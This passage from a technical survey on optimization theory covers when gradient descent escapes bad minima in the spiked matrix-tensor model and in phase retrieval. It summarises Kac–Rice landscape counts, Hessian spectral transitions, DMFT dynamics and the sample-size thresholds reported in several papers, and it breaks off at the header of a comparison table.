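where G is a symmetric Gaussian noise matrix whose eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2. The number h depends on the loss at that point and is typically larger where the loss is lower. The last term comes from the matrix observation alone, since the tensor's signal has no curvature at zero overlap. The tensor does contribute noise, which increases A and lowers κ.

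Without the signal term, the eigenvalues run from √A(h − 2) to √A(h + 2). If h < 2, a fixed fraction of directions lead downhill. If h > 2, the curvature is positive in every direction, so the point is a minimum. At h = 2 the lowest curvatures reach zero, and such points are called marginal minima or threshold states. They are the most numerous of the typical minima on the equator and have the highest loss.

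The flow from a random start begins at h = 0, where half the directions lead downhill. As the loss falls, h rises towards 2 and the downhill directions disappear. The flow slows along the almost flat directions that remain. In the numerical solutions with p = 3, h approaches 2, and the loss levels off at the value that the Kac–Rice calculation predicts for marginal minima. The flow never reaches the deeper bad minima, because it reaches the marginal ones first.

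What happens next depends on κ. The signal term is a rank-one spike in a noise matrix, so the BBP transition applies with κ in the role of λ. If κ < 1, the spike has no effect on the edge of the spectrum and the flow stays near the marginal minima. If κ > 1, one eigenvalue separates from the rest and moves to

√A (h − κ − 1/κ).

At h = 2 this equals −√A(κ − 1)²/κ, which is negative. The marginal minimum has become a saddle with one downhill direction, whose squared overlap with the signal is 1 − 1/κ². The flow leaves the saddle along this direction and continues to an informative minimum.

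Deeper minima remain stable up to a stronger signal, because the isolated eigenvalue is negative only if h < κ + 1/κ. For example, κ is about 1.016 at 1/Δ₂ = 1.4 and Δ_p = 4. By the Kac–Rice formula, the typical bad minima on the equator then range from h = 2 to about 2.0012, and the signal destabilizes only those with h below 2.0002. The rest are still minima, but they are deeper than the level at which the flow turns towards the signal.

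Setting κ = 1 gives the threshold

(1/Δ₂)² = 1/Δ₂ + (p−1)/Δ_p.

For p = 3 and Δ_p = 4, the solution is 1/Δ₂ = (1 + √3)/2 ≈ 1.37, close to the extrapolated 1.35. The version of AMP for the same loss has the threshold (1/Δ₂)² = 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ_p. The two formulas differ only in the factor p − 1, so gradient flow always needs a stronger matrix signal than this version of AMP.

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also simulated the flow at d = 65,535, with p = 3 and Δ_p = 1. A full tensor of this size has about 47 trillion distinct entries, so they used a sparse version with about four billion and adjusted the noise to compensate. Over 100 runs at each of four signal strengths 1/Δ₂, the average loss agreed well with the DMFT equations. At 2.3 and 2.7, the loss first approached the marginal level and then dropped, while at 1.5 it stayed at that level. At 1.9, just below the threshold of 2, some runs found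 the signal, which Sarao Mannelli and colleagues attribute to the finite dimension.

### The same threshold from the dynamics

The DMFT equations lead to the same condition without any counting of minima. As long as the overlap is small, it obeys

dm/dt = (1/Δ₂ − μ(t)) m(t) + (memory term).

Here μ(t) is the strength of the force that keeps the estimate on the sphere. The memory term arises because the estimate's earlier movement towards the signal has changed the current noise gradient.

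By the time the flow is close to the marginal minima, μ has settled at 2√A. Most of the memory comes from the recent past, during which the estimate has hardly moved. The contribution of the distant past is spread over such long times that it becomes negligible. The recent part equals A times the total response of the estimate to a steady push. This response is the average inverse curvature, which is 1/√A at h = 2, so the memory term is √A m. Adding everything up gives

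dm/dt ≈ (1/Δ₂ − √A) m.

The bracket changes sign at κ = 1, so it gives the right threshold. Above the threshold, it greatly overstates the growth rate because the calculation assumes that m barely changes while the recent memory builds up. Accounting for the growth of m during that time gives the rate √A(κ − 1)²/κ, which is the magnitude of the negative eigenvalue.

The same calculation applies to Langevin dynamics. At temperature one, where the long-run distribution is the posterior, the threshold for p = 3 becomes 1/Δ₂ = √(2/Δ_p) if Δ_p < 2, and 1 otherwise. At Δ_p = 1 this is 1.41, compared with 2 for gradient flow, so the thermal noise helps. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues had found in their numerical solutions at Δ₂ = 0.7 that Langevin dynamics took longer to find the signal as the tensor became less noisy, whereas AMP became faster.

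### How long the escape takes

For 1/Δ₂ = 1.5 and Δ_p = 4, where bad minima still exist, κ is 1.06 and the growth rate is only about 0.005 per unit of time. At 1/Δ₂ = 1.57 the rate is 0.011, which explains why the flow remains slow after the bad minima have gone. Near the threshold the rate is proportional to (κ − 1)², so the flow slows down in the same way as in the spiked matrix.

If the overlap grows at this rate from an initial value m₀, the escape time is about log(1/m₀) divided by the rate. At 1/Δ₂ = 1.5, escape takes about 940 time units from m₀ = 0.01, a typical random start at d = 10,000. It takes about 4,700 units from m₀ = 10⁻¹⁰ and 20,000 from 10⁻⁴². These figures are probably too high, since the overlap also grows while the flow is still falling towards the marginal minima.

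*Passed & Spurious* solves the equations from initial overlaps m₀ between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴². A random start would have an overlap of 10⁻⁴² only at d = 10⁸⁴. Escape took longer from smaller overlaps, but when the times were rescaled by a factor that depends only on m₀, all the curves coincided and diverged at the same value, 1.35. The threshold therefore does not seem to depend on how small the initial overlap is.

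How the time grows as the initial overlap m₀ shrinks is less clear from the numerical solutions. The paper gives the rescaling factor as 1.3^(log m₀), which would make the time a power of 1/m₀. Growth along a fixed downhill direction would make it logarithmic in 1/m₀, so a random start would need time of order log d. The logarithm is more plausible because the equation for a small overlap is linear, and its solution grows exponentially once the flow has settled near the marginal minima.

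### What is proved

The formula for the average number of minima and the state evolution of AMP are both proved. *Who is Afraid of Big Bad Minima?* states that the threshold for gradient flow is a conjecture, and derives it in two ways, both by calculations in the style of theoretical physics. When the paper appeared, mathematicians had proved the DMFT equations for closely related models without a signal, but only over a time span that stays fixed as d grows, which is too short for gradient flow to escape from a random start when d is large.

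Later work has confirmed part of the picture. *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* (2023) proves that Langevin dynamics at low temperature approaches the energy of the marginal minima, as physicists had predicted. This result covers only pure noise landscapes built from a tensor of a single order. The paper's proof of the dynamical equations also covers mixtures of several orders, but neither result covers the escape towards a signal.

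The energy prediction can fail for mixtures. *On weak ergodicity breaking in mean-field spin glasses* (2023) reports numerical evidence that when a landscape combines two tensors of very different orders, gradient descent from a random start levels off above the predicted energy and keeps some memory of where it began. *Rethinking mean-field glassy dynamics and its relation with the energy landscape* (2019) found that, in a mixture of orders 3 and 4, gradient descent ends below the predicted energy if its starting point is prepared at a low enough temperature. In both cases the flow still approaches marginal minima. How the starting point determines the final energy is an open problem, according to *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025).

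These exceptions affect the threshold less than one might expect, because in the matrix-tensor model κ is the same at every critical point on the equator, whatever its loss. The Hessian argument therefore needs to assume only that the flow ends at marginal minima. The exceptions weaken the dynamical argument more, because it also assumes that the distant past has no lasting influence.

The model is also unusual because κ is the same everywhere. In *Statistical physics of complex systems*, Urbani (2024), who co-wrote *Passed & Spurious*, calls it "the (pathological) exception rather than the rule". The explanation requires all the minima that attract the flow to become unstable at the same signal strength, and nothing else to then trap the flow on its way to the signal. Urbani expects both conditions to fail in general, and names phase retrieval as a more realistic case in which they do.

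## Phase retrieval with ample data: escape in logarithmic time

In phase retrieval, more data can remove the bad minima near the equator, which in the matrix-tensor model remain until the signal is strong enough. If n/d grows like a sufficiently high power of log d, the empirical loss stays close to the population loss along the whole path of gradient descent, and we can calculate the path by hand.

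### Two recursions and a ring of saddles

With responses y_i = (x_i·θ*)², the squared loss is

f(θ) = (1/4n) Σ ((x_i·θ)² − y_i)².

The estimate θ can now have any length r. To average the gradient over the data, we integrate by parts. For a Gaussian vector x, the average of g(x)x equals the average gradient of g. The average of (x·θ)³x is therefore 3r²θ, and that of (x·θ*)²(x·θ)x is θ + 2(θ·θ*)θ*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the population gradient

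∇F(θ) = (3r² − 1)θ − 2(θ·θ*)θ*.

Write a = θ·θ* for the signal part of the estimate and b for the length of the part orthogonal to θ*, so that r² = a² + b² and the overlap is a/r. A gradient step of size η then multiplies

- a by 1 + 3η(1 − r²),
- b by 1 + η(1 − 3r²).

A step leaves a unchanged only if a = 0 or r = 1, and it leaves b unchanged only if b = 0 or r² = 1/3. The critical points are therefore ±θ*, the origin, and a ring of points with zero overlap and r² = 1/3, which in d dimensions is a sphere of dimension d − 2.

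The population loss is 1 at a typical random start of length one, 3/4 at the origin, 2/3 on the ring and 0 at the signal. On the ring, the loss has curvature 2 in the radial direction, −2 along the signal and 0 along the ring itself, so every point on the ring is a saddle. An estimate with exactly zero overlap with the signal would shrink to the ring and stay there.

### Why the saddles cause no delay

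The two growth factors always differ by exactly 2η, whatever the length of the estimate. Each step therefore multiplies the ratio a/b by

1 + 2η/(1 + η(1 − 3r²)).

For η = 0.1 this is 1.2 on the ring, and it lies between 1.18 and 1.25 for every length up to one. The ratio keeps growing at nearly the same rate as the estimate passes the saddles. On the ring b is constant, so the signal part itself grows by 1 + 2η per step. At this rate, growth from 1/√d to order one takes

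log d / (2 log(1 + 2η))

steps. With η = 0.1, that is about 19 steps at d = 1,000 and 38 at d = 1,000,000. For infinitely small steps the ratio grows exactly like e^(2t), which gives the time (1/4) log d found earlier for information exponent 2.

The table follows the two recursions for η = 0.1 and d = 1,000, from a start of length one with overlap 1/√d.

| Step | Signal part a | Orthogonal part b | Overlap | Distance to the signal |
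|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 25 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The estimate first shrinks towards the ring, where b would be 0.58. From step 5 to step 15, its distance to the signal falls by only about a fifth, while the overlap grows more than fivefold. Someone who watched only the distance would think that the algorithm had stalled.

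A very short starting vector would not speed up the search. Near the origin, the empirical update multiplies θ by approximately I + (η/n) Σ y_i x_i x_iᵀ, so gradient descent begins as the power iteration that computes a spectral start with T(y) = y. The ratio a/b then grows by a factor of 1.18 per step, slightly less than on the ring.

### From the population loss to the data

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent with Random Initialization*, proved that gradient descent on the empirical loss, with one fixed dataset and a small constant step size, follows these recursions closely. If n is at least a constant times d log¹³ n, the distance to θ* or −θ* falls below ε within order log d + log(1/ε) steps, with probability tending to one. The log d term counts the steps of the search, and the log(1/ε) term counts those of the final convergence, where each step multiplies the error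 by at most 1 − η/2.

The size of the sampling noise suggests why n must exceed d. At a fixed point on the ring, the component of the empirical gradient along the signal has a standard deviation of about 1.9/√n. The push towards the signal is 2a, or 2/√d at a typical start, which is about √(n/d) times the noise. Even with n = 10d, the noise is about 30% of the push.

This estimate assumes that θ is independent of the data, which is no longer true after the first step. There are points where the deviation is of order one, and a bound that covers every point the algorithm might visit is too large by a factor of about √d. Chen and colleagues therefore show that the actual path remains almost independent of the parts of the data that matter, by comparing it with hypothetical runs of gradient descent from the same start on slightly altered data.

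If a run leaves out sample i, its path is independent of x_i, so its projection on x_i is at most of order √(log n). This path differs from the actual path, which uses all the samples, by only about √d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Since x_i has length about √d, the projections of the two paths on x_i differ by about d/n. The actual path's projection on every sample is therefore also small, and no single sample can dominate the gradient.

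A second kind of run controls the deviation along the signal, whose most delicate part is an average of terms

(x_i·θ_⊥)³(x_i·θ*),

where θ_⊥ is the orthogonal part of the estimate. The responses depend only on the square of x_i·θ*. The proof can therefore replace the sign of this projection by a random one without changing any response. The path computed from the altered samples is independent of the true signs. With this path in place of θ_⊥, the average becomes a sum of terms with independent random signs, and its size is only about 1/√n.

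The proof also needs runs that make both changes at once. It then shows by induction that the altered paths stay close to the real one. The gap between the real path and the random-sign path grows no faster than the signal part, up to a factor that stays bounded over order log d steps, so the gap stays small relative to the signal part throughout the search. Once the signal part exceeds about 1/log⁵ n, the proof needs only the leave-one-out runs.

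The theorem assumes that the initial signal part is at least 1/√(d log d) in absolute value. At d = 1,000, about 30% of random starts fail this condition, although the share tends to zero as d grows. The recursions suggest that these starts still succeed but take longer, since a signal part ten times smaller needs about 13 more steps at η = 0.1. If the length of the signal is unknown, the user can start from a random unit vector multiplied by the square root of the average response, and the theorem still holds.

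The required sample size is impractical. Even with the unspecified constant set to one, the condition requires about 10²⁶ samples at d = 1,000, whereas Chen and colleagues needed only 10,000 in their experiments. They ran gradient descent with n = 10d and η = 0.1 at five dimensions from 100 to 1,000. The error stayed nearly flat for a few tens of steps and then fell geometrically, reaching five-digit accuracy within about 200 steps. The population recursions would reach that accuracy in about 70 steps at d = 1,000. The difference probably arises near the signal, where the empirical loss at n = 10d is flatter in some directions than the population loss.

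### What the landscape alone can guarantee

Sun, Qu and Wright (2018) had earlier studied the shape of the empirical loss instead of the path of the iterates. They proved that with order d log³ d samples the squared loss has no bad minima and all its saddles are strict. They recovered the signal from a random start with a trust-region method, which uses second derivatives to leave saddles. Tan and Vershynin (2023) point out in *Online Stochastic Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Initialization Solves Non-smooth, Non-convex Phase Retrieval* that the same landscape gives polynomial-time guarantees for other saddle-escaping methods, such as gradient descent with added perturbations.

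The landscape gives no useful time bound for plain gradient descent. Chen and colleagues cite examples of other loss functions on which gradient descent from a random start takes exponential time to escape strict saddles. For perturbed gradient descent, they calculate that the general theory gives a bound of order d³ steps in phase retrieval, or about a billion at d = 1,000. That bound depends on the worst curvature anywhere in the region, which is of order d at points aligned with a single sample, but the actual path never goes near such points.

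Even proving convergence without a rate takes extra work, because the standard theorem assumes that the gradient's rate of change is bounded, which is not true for the quartic loss. Fougereux, Josz and Li (2024) show in *Global convergence of gradient descent for phase retrieval* that the paths of gradient flow stay bounded when the average of the tensors x_i^(⊗4) is close to its Gaussian value. This boundedness lets them prove that gradient descent with small enough steps converges to the signal from almost every start.

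Fougereux and colleagues list later work that lowers the sample size for a benign landscape to order d log d, and report that going lower is difficult because the loss is then no longer convex around the signal. A short calculation shows how the convexity fails. The largest of n responses is about 2 log n. If x₁ is the sample with this response, moving the estimate from θ* a distance of about √(2 log n/d) along x₁ makes x₁·θ = 0. In the direction of x₁, this sample then contributes a curvature of −y₁‖x₁‖²/n, or about −2(log n)d/n, while the other samples together contribute about 2, so the total is positive only if n exceeds d log n.

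### Other losses have other minima

The logarithm comes from the quartic growth of the squared loss, which gives large responses too much weight. The amplitude loss (|x·θ| − |x·θ*|)² grows only quadratically and often succeeds with fewer samples in simulations, but it has a sharp ridge wherever x_i·θ = 0 for some sample. *Solving Phase Retrieval with Random Initial Guess Is Nearly as Good* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) rounds off these ridges. One version replaces the ratio t = |x·θ|/|x·θ*| with t² + 1/4 whenever t is below 1/2, which joins the original function smoothly at t = 1/2.

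With this change, order d samples are enough. Except with exponentially small probability, the smoothed loss has no bad minima, and every other critical point has a direction of negative curvature. Cai and colleagues prove this by dividing the space into regions. Near ±θ* the loss is strongly convex, and near the equator it curves downwards along the signal, provided the estimate's norm is not too large. Elsewhere the gradient does not vanish. This theorem describes the landscape and does not bound the number of steps. There are proofs for gradient descent itself with order d samples, for a truncated link.

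Cai and colleagues state that the original amplitude loss has bad minima however many samples there are. Later work treats this as an open question, according to Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*. They settle the corresponding question for the robust loss

(1/n) Σ |(x_i·θ)² − (x_i·θ*)²|,

which grows only in proportion to each error and so gives outliers less weight.

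Like the population squared loss, the population version of this loss has minima only at ±θ* and a ring of saddles at zero overlap, though here the ring has radius 0.44. But for every fixed d ≥ 4, the probability that the empirical loss has a sharp bad minimum stays above 0.136 as n tends to infinity, and the expected number of such minima grows at least as fast as n^(d/2 − 1).

A one-dimensional example shows how bad minima can persist however much data there is. Let the population loss be −t², and let sampling add g|t|/√n, where g is a standard Gaussian. If g is positive, which happens half the time, the linear term outweighs the quadratic one close enough to zero, so the origin becomes a minimum. More data makes the dip smaller but no less likely. With a smooth loss, a small sampling error would only shift the critical point slightly and leave its negative curvature in place.

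In phase retrieval, each sample contributes a V-shaped crease along the points where |x_i·θ| = |x_i·θ*|. A sharp bad minimum occurs where d creases meet and their slopes balance. Wang and colleagues count these points in a tube of width of order 1/√n around the ring, an approach ChatGPT proposed. They use the Kac–Rice formula to compute the mean and second moment of the count, which together show that the large mean does not come only from rare datasets with very many minima.

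These minima seem to do little harm in practice. In the one-dimensional example with g = 1 and n = 10,000, the dip extends only 0.005 to each side of the origin and is 0.000025 deep. Wang and colleagues tested a subgradient method, the analogue of gradient descent for losses with creases, adding a small random perturbation at each step. They used d = 100 and started runs at various distances from the ring. The distance had little effect, but the share of runs that found the signal rose steeply near n/d = 4.

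This experiment does not show how many of its datasets had bad minima. Wang and colleagues searched for them exhaustively only at d = 4, with 12 to 64 samples, and found at least one in more than half of the datasets at every sample size. The theorem keeps d fixed as n grows, so it does not establish how common such minima are at d = 100 and n = 400.

### One sample at a time, from any start

Tan and Vershynin run one-pass SGD on the original amplitude loss. They draw each x uniformly from the sphere of radius √d and use steps of size 1/d. The estimates that fit a given sample lie on two parallel hyperplanes, x·θ = |x·θ*| and x·θ = −|x·θ*|, and the update projects the current estimate onto the nearer one. This is the randomized Kaczmarz method, a standard way to solve large linear systems, adapted to unknown signs.

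They prove that order d log d samples suffice from any starting direction, including one exactly on the equator. A very long starting vector adds a term to this count proportional to d times the logarithm of the vector's length. The theorem assumes noiseless responses. Its guaranteed probability of success approaches only 0.8 as d grows.

As in online PCA, the average push and the accumulated noise are equally large at a random start. Two numbers, r² and a, determine the progress of the algorithm. The average change in r² per sample is (1 − r²)/d, so the length settles near one. Near the equator, Tan and Vershynin's formula for the average change in a reduces to

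(4/(πr) − 1) a/d.

At r = 1, the signal part therefore grows at a rate of about 0.27 per d samples. If it keeps growing at this rate from 1/√d to order one, a random start at d = 10,000 needs about 169,000 samples.

For comparison, under gradient flow on the population loss, the estimate would settle on the equator at length 2/π, where the growth rate is 1. The noise in single-sample gradients lengthens the estimate and cuts the growth rate to about a quarter. The same effect appeared earlier for one-pass SGD on the squared loss.

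Tan and Vershynin have to show that noise does not keep *a* near zero. They compare *a* with a simpler process that is more likely to stay near zero, and bound that process's second moment from below and its fourth moment from above. A random variable that satisfies both bounds cannot have almost all its probability near zero.

### Other data distributions and longer runs

The random-sign argument of Chen and colleagues uses special properties of Gaussian data. Han developed a more general method, which covers samples whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero, variance one and no heavy tails. When n/d is large, gradient descent stays close to the path it would follow on the population loss for Gaussian data. Its projections on the individual samples also stay small, so the near-independence found in phase retrieval is a general property of gradient descent in these models. These results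 can hold until the algorithm converges, if the population path converges and its search phase does not amplify errors too much.

For a link whose slope never vanishes, such as the logistic function, the search is very short, and n/d only has to exceed a power of log d. In phase retrieval, the search takes order log d steps, and Han's theorem requires n/d² to exceed a power of log d. The requirements differ because the instability of the saddles amplifies the signal part by about √d during the search, and amplifies any error in that direction by the same factor. The general argument bounds the initial error only by about √(d/n), which grows to d/√n and is small only if n is much larger than d². For Gaussian data, the argument with random-sign runs keeps the error in proportion to the signal part, so a much smaller n is enough.

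The theorem also requires the third moment of every coordinate to be zero. Without this condition, replacing the data with Gaussian data introduces an initial error of about 1/√d, which the search amplifies to order one. The condition reduces the initial error to about 1/d.

Han tested both requirements with n = 3,000 samples and dimensions d = 50, 100 and 150. At d = 50, where n is 1.2d², coordinates equal to ±1 gave the same behaviour as Gaussian ones, but coordinates from a shifted exponential distribution, which has a nonzero third moment, did not. At the two larger dimensions, neither distribution matched the Gaussian runs. Han conjectures that the third-moment condition is necessary even when n is much larger than d², and that for smaller n the outcome may depend on the distribution of the data.

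The evidence for the first conjecture is weak. The average gradient of the squared loss involves only the second and fourth moments of the coordinates. A third moment can therefore matter only through sampling noise, which should become negligible when n is much larger than d². The exponential distribution also has a much larger fourth moment than the Gaussian, and the simulations do not separate the effect of the fourth moment from that of the third. Gradient descent can also still recover the signal from non-Gaussian data when n is smaller. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues with coordinates of ±1, d = 1,000 and n = 10d, it converged quickly from a random start.

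When n/d stays fixed as d grows, gradient descent no longer stays close to a single predictable path. DMFT applies instead, but only for a number of steps that is fixed or grows very slowly with d. Han shows that the two theories agree over a fixed number of steps when n/d is large, and lists as an open problem when DMFT remains valid for long runs. Escape from a random start takes a long run, so the sharp thresholds in n/d that physicists have calculated for gradient descent rely on an extension of DMFT that has not yet been proved.

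## Phase retrieval with data proportional to the dimension: where gradient descent is trapped

If n/d stays fixed as d grows, the empirical gradient already differs from the population gradient at the first step. For the squared loss of the previous section, with the estimate on the unit sphere, the population loss at a random start pushes the estimate towards the signal with strength 2m, about 0.02 at d = 10,000. Sampling noise adds a component of variance 12/n in every direction perpendicular to both the estimate and the signal, because the average of ((x·θ)² − (x·θ*)²)²(x·θ)² is 15 − 6 + 3 = 12. Over d directions, these components form a vector of length √(12d/n). At n = 12d this length is one, fifty times the push towards the signal, and it does not shrink as d grows.

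Gradient descent therefore begins by overfitting. It lowers the loss on the n samples by moving in directions nearly orthogonal to the signal, and it can end in a bad minimum on the equator.

Without noise in the responses, weak recovery is possible from n/d = 1/2, and AMP achieves full recovery from about n/d = 1.13. With unlimited computing time, full recovery would be possible from n/d = 1. Gradient descent from a random start needs several times as much data, and the amount depends strongly on the loss.

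### The level at which the loss stalls

In *Complex Dynamics in Simple Neural Networks*, Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2020) ran gradient descent with small steps on the squared loss, keeping the estimate on the sphere. They also ran it with random responses to see where it goes without a signal, and the loss slowly approached a plateau. They identified this plateau with the marginal minima of the matrix-tensor model, which are minima whose lowest curvature is zero.

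With the true responses and d = 16,384, the loss approached the same plateau. At n/d = 6 it stayed there, but at n/d = 18 and 24 it soon fell to zero. At n/d = 12, some runs recovered the signal while others remained near the plateau for a long time.

The Hessian explains how a run can leave the plateau. For the squared loss it is

(1/n) Σ w_i x_i x_iᵀ − μI, with w_i = 3(x_i·θ)² − y_i,

where μ comes from keeping the estimate on the sphere. Apart from this shift, it has the same form as the matrix behind a spectral start, with −w_i in place of T(y_i). A BBP transition therefore determines whether its lowest eigenvector correlates with the signal. In a run at d = 2,048 and n/d = 10, the lowest eigenvalue separated from the others after about 1,210 steps, just as the loss crossed the plateau level. The run then followed this direction to the signal.

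Predicting the transition requires the joint distribution of x·θ and x·θ* over the samples at a marginal minimum. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues approximated this distribution with the replica method and obtained a threshold of n/d ≈ 13.8. Because the threshold is finite, they conjectured that order d samples are enough for gradient descent to recover the signal from a random start. Later proofs confirm this for modified losses.

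Simulations by Sarao Mannelli and colleagues succeeded with much less data. They used dimensions from 32 to 8,192, with 125,000 runs at the smallest dimension and 500 at the largest. A large fraction of runs found the signal at n/d below about 7. The researchers could not explain the gap or tell whether it would persist at larger d.

### A downhill direction that disappears

The missing piece was the Hessian early in the descent, which Bonnaire, Biroli and Cammarota (2024), in *From Zero to Hero*, followed from the random start to the plateau. They used the normalized loss

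((x·θ)² − y)²/(c + y), with c = 1.

With the plain squared loss, a sample with a very large response can have a very negative weight w_i. For large n, the steepest downhill directions at a random start would therefore point along single samples. Dividing by c + y keeps every weight above −4.

With this loss, the lowest eigenvector of the Hessian at a random start correlates with the signal once n/d exceeds 1.13. This value depends on c, so its agreement with AMP's threshold is a coincidence. The n/d needed for the correlation rises as the descent proceeds. At n/d ≈ 5.05, the correlation lasts only until time 3. At the marginal minima, it exists only when n/d exceeds 6.55.

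With the plain squared loss, the downhill direction along the signal disappears from the average curvature because gradient descent fits the samples that create it. At a random start, the average curvature is −2 along the signal and zero in the other directions. The negative value comes from samples with a large response y and a small projection x·θ, whose weights are negative and whose vectors x have a large component along the signal. These samples also have large errors, so gradient descent soon adjusts the estimate to fit them. If an estimate on the equator could fit every response, each weight would equal 2y, and the average curvature would be 6 along the signal and 2 in the other directions. Overfitting would then have changed the signal from the direction of most negative curvature to the direction of most positive curvature. A real estimate fits the responses only partly, but this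 still shifts the curvature toward those values.

In the limit of infinite d, the early downhill direction does not help gradient descent escape the equator, because the direction lasts only for a fixed time and escape takes time of order log d. In this limit, the descent ends at the marginal minima for every n/d between 1.13 and 6.55.

At finite d, the estimate may leave the equator before it is trapped there. The time this takes only doubles from d = 1,000 to d = 1,000,000, so even very large problems can behave differently from the infinite-d limit. In one run at d = 2,048 and n/d = 3.1, the overlap grew while the loss was falling and had reached about 0.4 in absolute value at the plateau. There was still a downhill direction towards the signal at that overlap, and the run succeeded, whereas the marginal minima on the equator are stable at the same n/d.

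Bonnaire and colleagues also measured how the data requirement depends on d. Between d = 256 and d = 8,192, the ratio at which a given share of runs succeeded grew roughly in proportion to log d, for shares from 10% to 40%. The ratio remained at about 3.5 or less, far below 6.55.

To remove the early advantage, Bonnaire and colleagues held the estimate on the equator for 60,000 steps by subtracting its component along the signal, then released it. This requires knowing the signal, so it serves only as a diagnostic. With this change, the success curves for d = 512, 1,024 and 2,048 met near n/d = 5.5. They suspect that finite-size effects explain the remaining difference from 6.55.

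The same mechanism probably explains most of the gap between 13.8 and 7 for the plain squared loss. Error in the replica approximation may also contribute, but for the normalized loss the approximation gives 6.9, within about 5% of the value from sampled minima. The matrix-tensor model has no such early window, because the signal-to-noise ratio in its Hessian is the same everywhere on the equator.

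### Which minima hold the descent

The plateau theory assumes that only the marginal minima matter. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, tested this with a Kac–Rice count for the normalized loss with c = 0.01. This count is harder than in the matrix-tensor model because the loss is a sum over samples rather than a Gaussian function. Their formula gives an upper bound on the average number of minima by maximizing the contribution over all joint distributions of x·θ and x·θ*. The maximizing distribution also gives a prediction for the Hessian at the minima.

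The count does not register a single eigenvalue that separates from the rest of the spectrum. Maillard and colleagues therefore checked separately whether the predicted Hessian has a downhill direction correlated with the signal. On the equator, they found the following order as n/d increases:

- At 2.76, the bad minima with the highest loss become unstable towards the signal.
- The typical minima, which are the most numerous, follow at a ratio close to 4.
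- At 4.39, the minima with the lowest loss become unstable too.
- At 7.49, the bound on the number of minima falls below one.

Between the last two values, all the points that the formula counts as minima have a downhill direction, so they are saddles. The landscape therefore loses its bad minima near n/d = 4.39. The count alone would show this only at a much larger ratio, because it still grows exponentially with d in this range. At n/d = 6.5, the bound is about e^(0.007d), or e⁷⁰ at d = 10,000.

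The simulations used d = 512 and between 1,000 and 2,400 runs for every setting, again with a phase in which the overlap was held fixed. For runs started on the equator, the ratio at which about half succeeded agreed well with the ratio at which typical minima become unstable. Maillard and colleagues take this as evidence that gradient descent succeeds while exponentially many bad minima remain. By their own stability analysis, however, this can be true only for ratios between about 4 and 4.39. Above that range, no bad minima remain on the equator.

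The failed runs support the theory more directly. Their final losses were close to the value predicted for typical minima. At n/d = 3.5 and 4.5, the Hessian spectrum and the joint distribution of x·θ and x·θ* also matched the predictions. At these minima the estimate θ is orthogonal to the signal θ*, yet (x·θ)² is close to the observed response for many of the data points.

None of this is a complete proof. The starting formulas for the average count are essentially rigorous, but their simplification and the stability analysis use methods from theoretical physics. The count is also an average, which can differ from the typical value. It does not determine which minima attract gradient descent, so the choice of the typical minima rests on the simulations.

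### A single neuron, with a theorem about its Hessian

Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, make the spectral part of this argument rigorous. Their theory covers two-layer neural networks, and their main example is a single neuron trained on phase retrieval data. The neuron predicts the response as σ(θ·x), where σ(z) = zΦ(z) is the GeLU activation function and Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function. They use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to 1 and grows linearly beyond that.

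GeLU is close to zero for very negative inputs, so this neuron cannot reproduce z² and the loss remains positive. Success here means finding the signal's direction. Full-batch gradient descent starts from a random unit vector, and the length of θ can change.

The Hessian again has the form (1/n) Σ w_i x_i x_iᵀ, now with weights that depend on the activation, the loss and the current estimate. Write δ = n/d, and let G be the weight of a typical sample after t steps and V its projection x·θ*. Most eigenvalues form a bulk. For a number z below the bulk, let α(z) be the average of 1/(ℓ − z) over the eigenvalues ℓ in the bulk. It satisfies

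z + 1/α = E[δG/(δ + Gα)].

An eigenvalue with an informative eigenvector lies at any z below both zero and the bulk that solves

z = E[δGV²/(δ + Gα(z))].

When δ is very large, both fractions simplify. The bulk shrinks to the single value E[G], and the informative eigenvalue moves to E[GV²], the average curvature along the signal. At smaller δ, the bulk is wide and can absorb this eigenvalue. The threshold δ*(t) is the smallest δ at which the second equation has a solution.

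The theorem holds for every fixed number of steps t as d grows. Above δ*(t), the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector has a positive squared overlap with the signal. Montanari and Wang give a formula for this overlap. Below δ*(t), none of the lowest eigenvectors correlates with the signal.

The proof is difficult because the estimate and the Hessian depend on the same data. But after t steps, gradient descent has used the n × d data matrix only through a fixed number of matrix–vector products. Conditional on these products, the rest of the Gaussian matrix keeps its original distribution. The Hessian is therefore a matrix built from fresh data plus a correction of fixed rank. The correction cannot change the bulk of the spectrum, so the remaining task is to find the isolated eigenvalues it creates.

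Montanari and Wang computed the thresholds by simulating the DMFT equations. For GeLU, δ*(t) rises from about 4.35 at the random start to 5.85 after ten steps, and extrapolation to long times gives about 6.0. They also tried the activation 9(1 − exp(−z²/9)), called Quad, which is close to z² for small z. Its threshold rises from about 2.0 to 3.6.

### From a fixed number of steps to log d steps

The theorem describes the curvature at the current estimate but does not show that gradient descent finds the signal. Montanari and Wang prove that after any fixed number of steps, the overlap tends to zero as d grows. Gradient descent needs on the order of log d steps to use the downhill direction, and the theorem does not cover that many. Montanari and Wang hypothesize that the long-time limit of δ*(t) determines success on this longer time scale. Their theorem about the limit assumes that the DMFT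 process converges.

Simulations support the hypothesis. They used d = 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, with 60 runs for each combination of d and n/d and at most 1,000 steps per run. A run counted as a success if its overlap reached 1/2. The success rate rose from near zero to near one around n/d = 6.0 for GeLU and 3.6 for Quad, as predicted.

The table compares the thresholds in the four studies. The third column gives the ratio above which the Hessian at a random start has an informative lowest eigenvector, for the studies that report it.

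| Study | Loss or model | At the start | Predicted for large d | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
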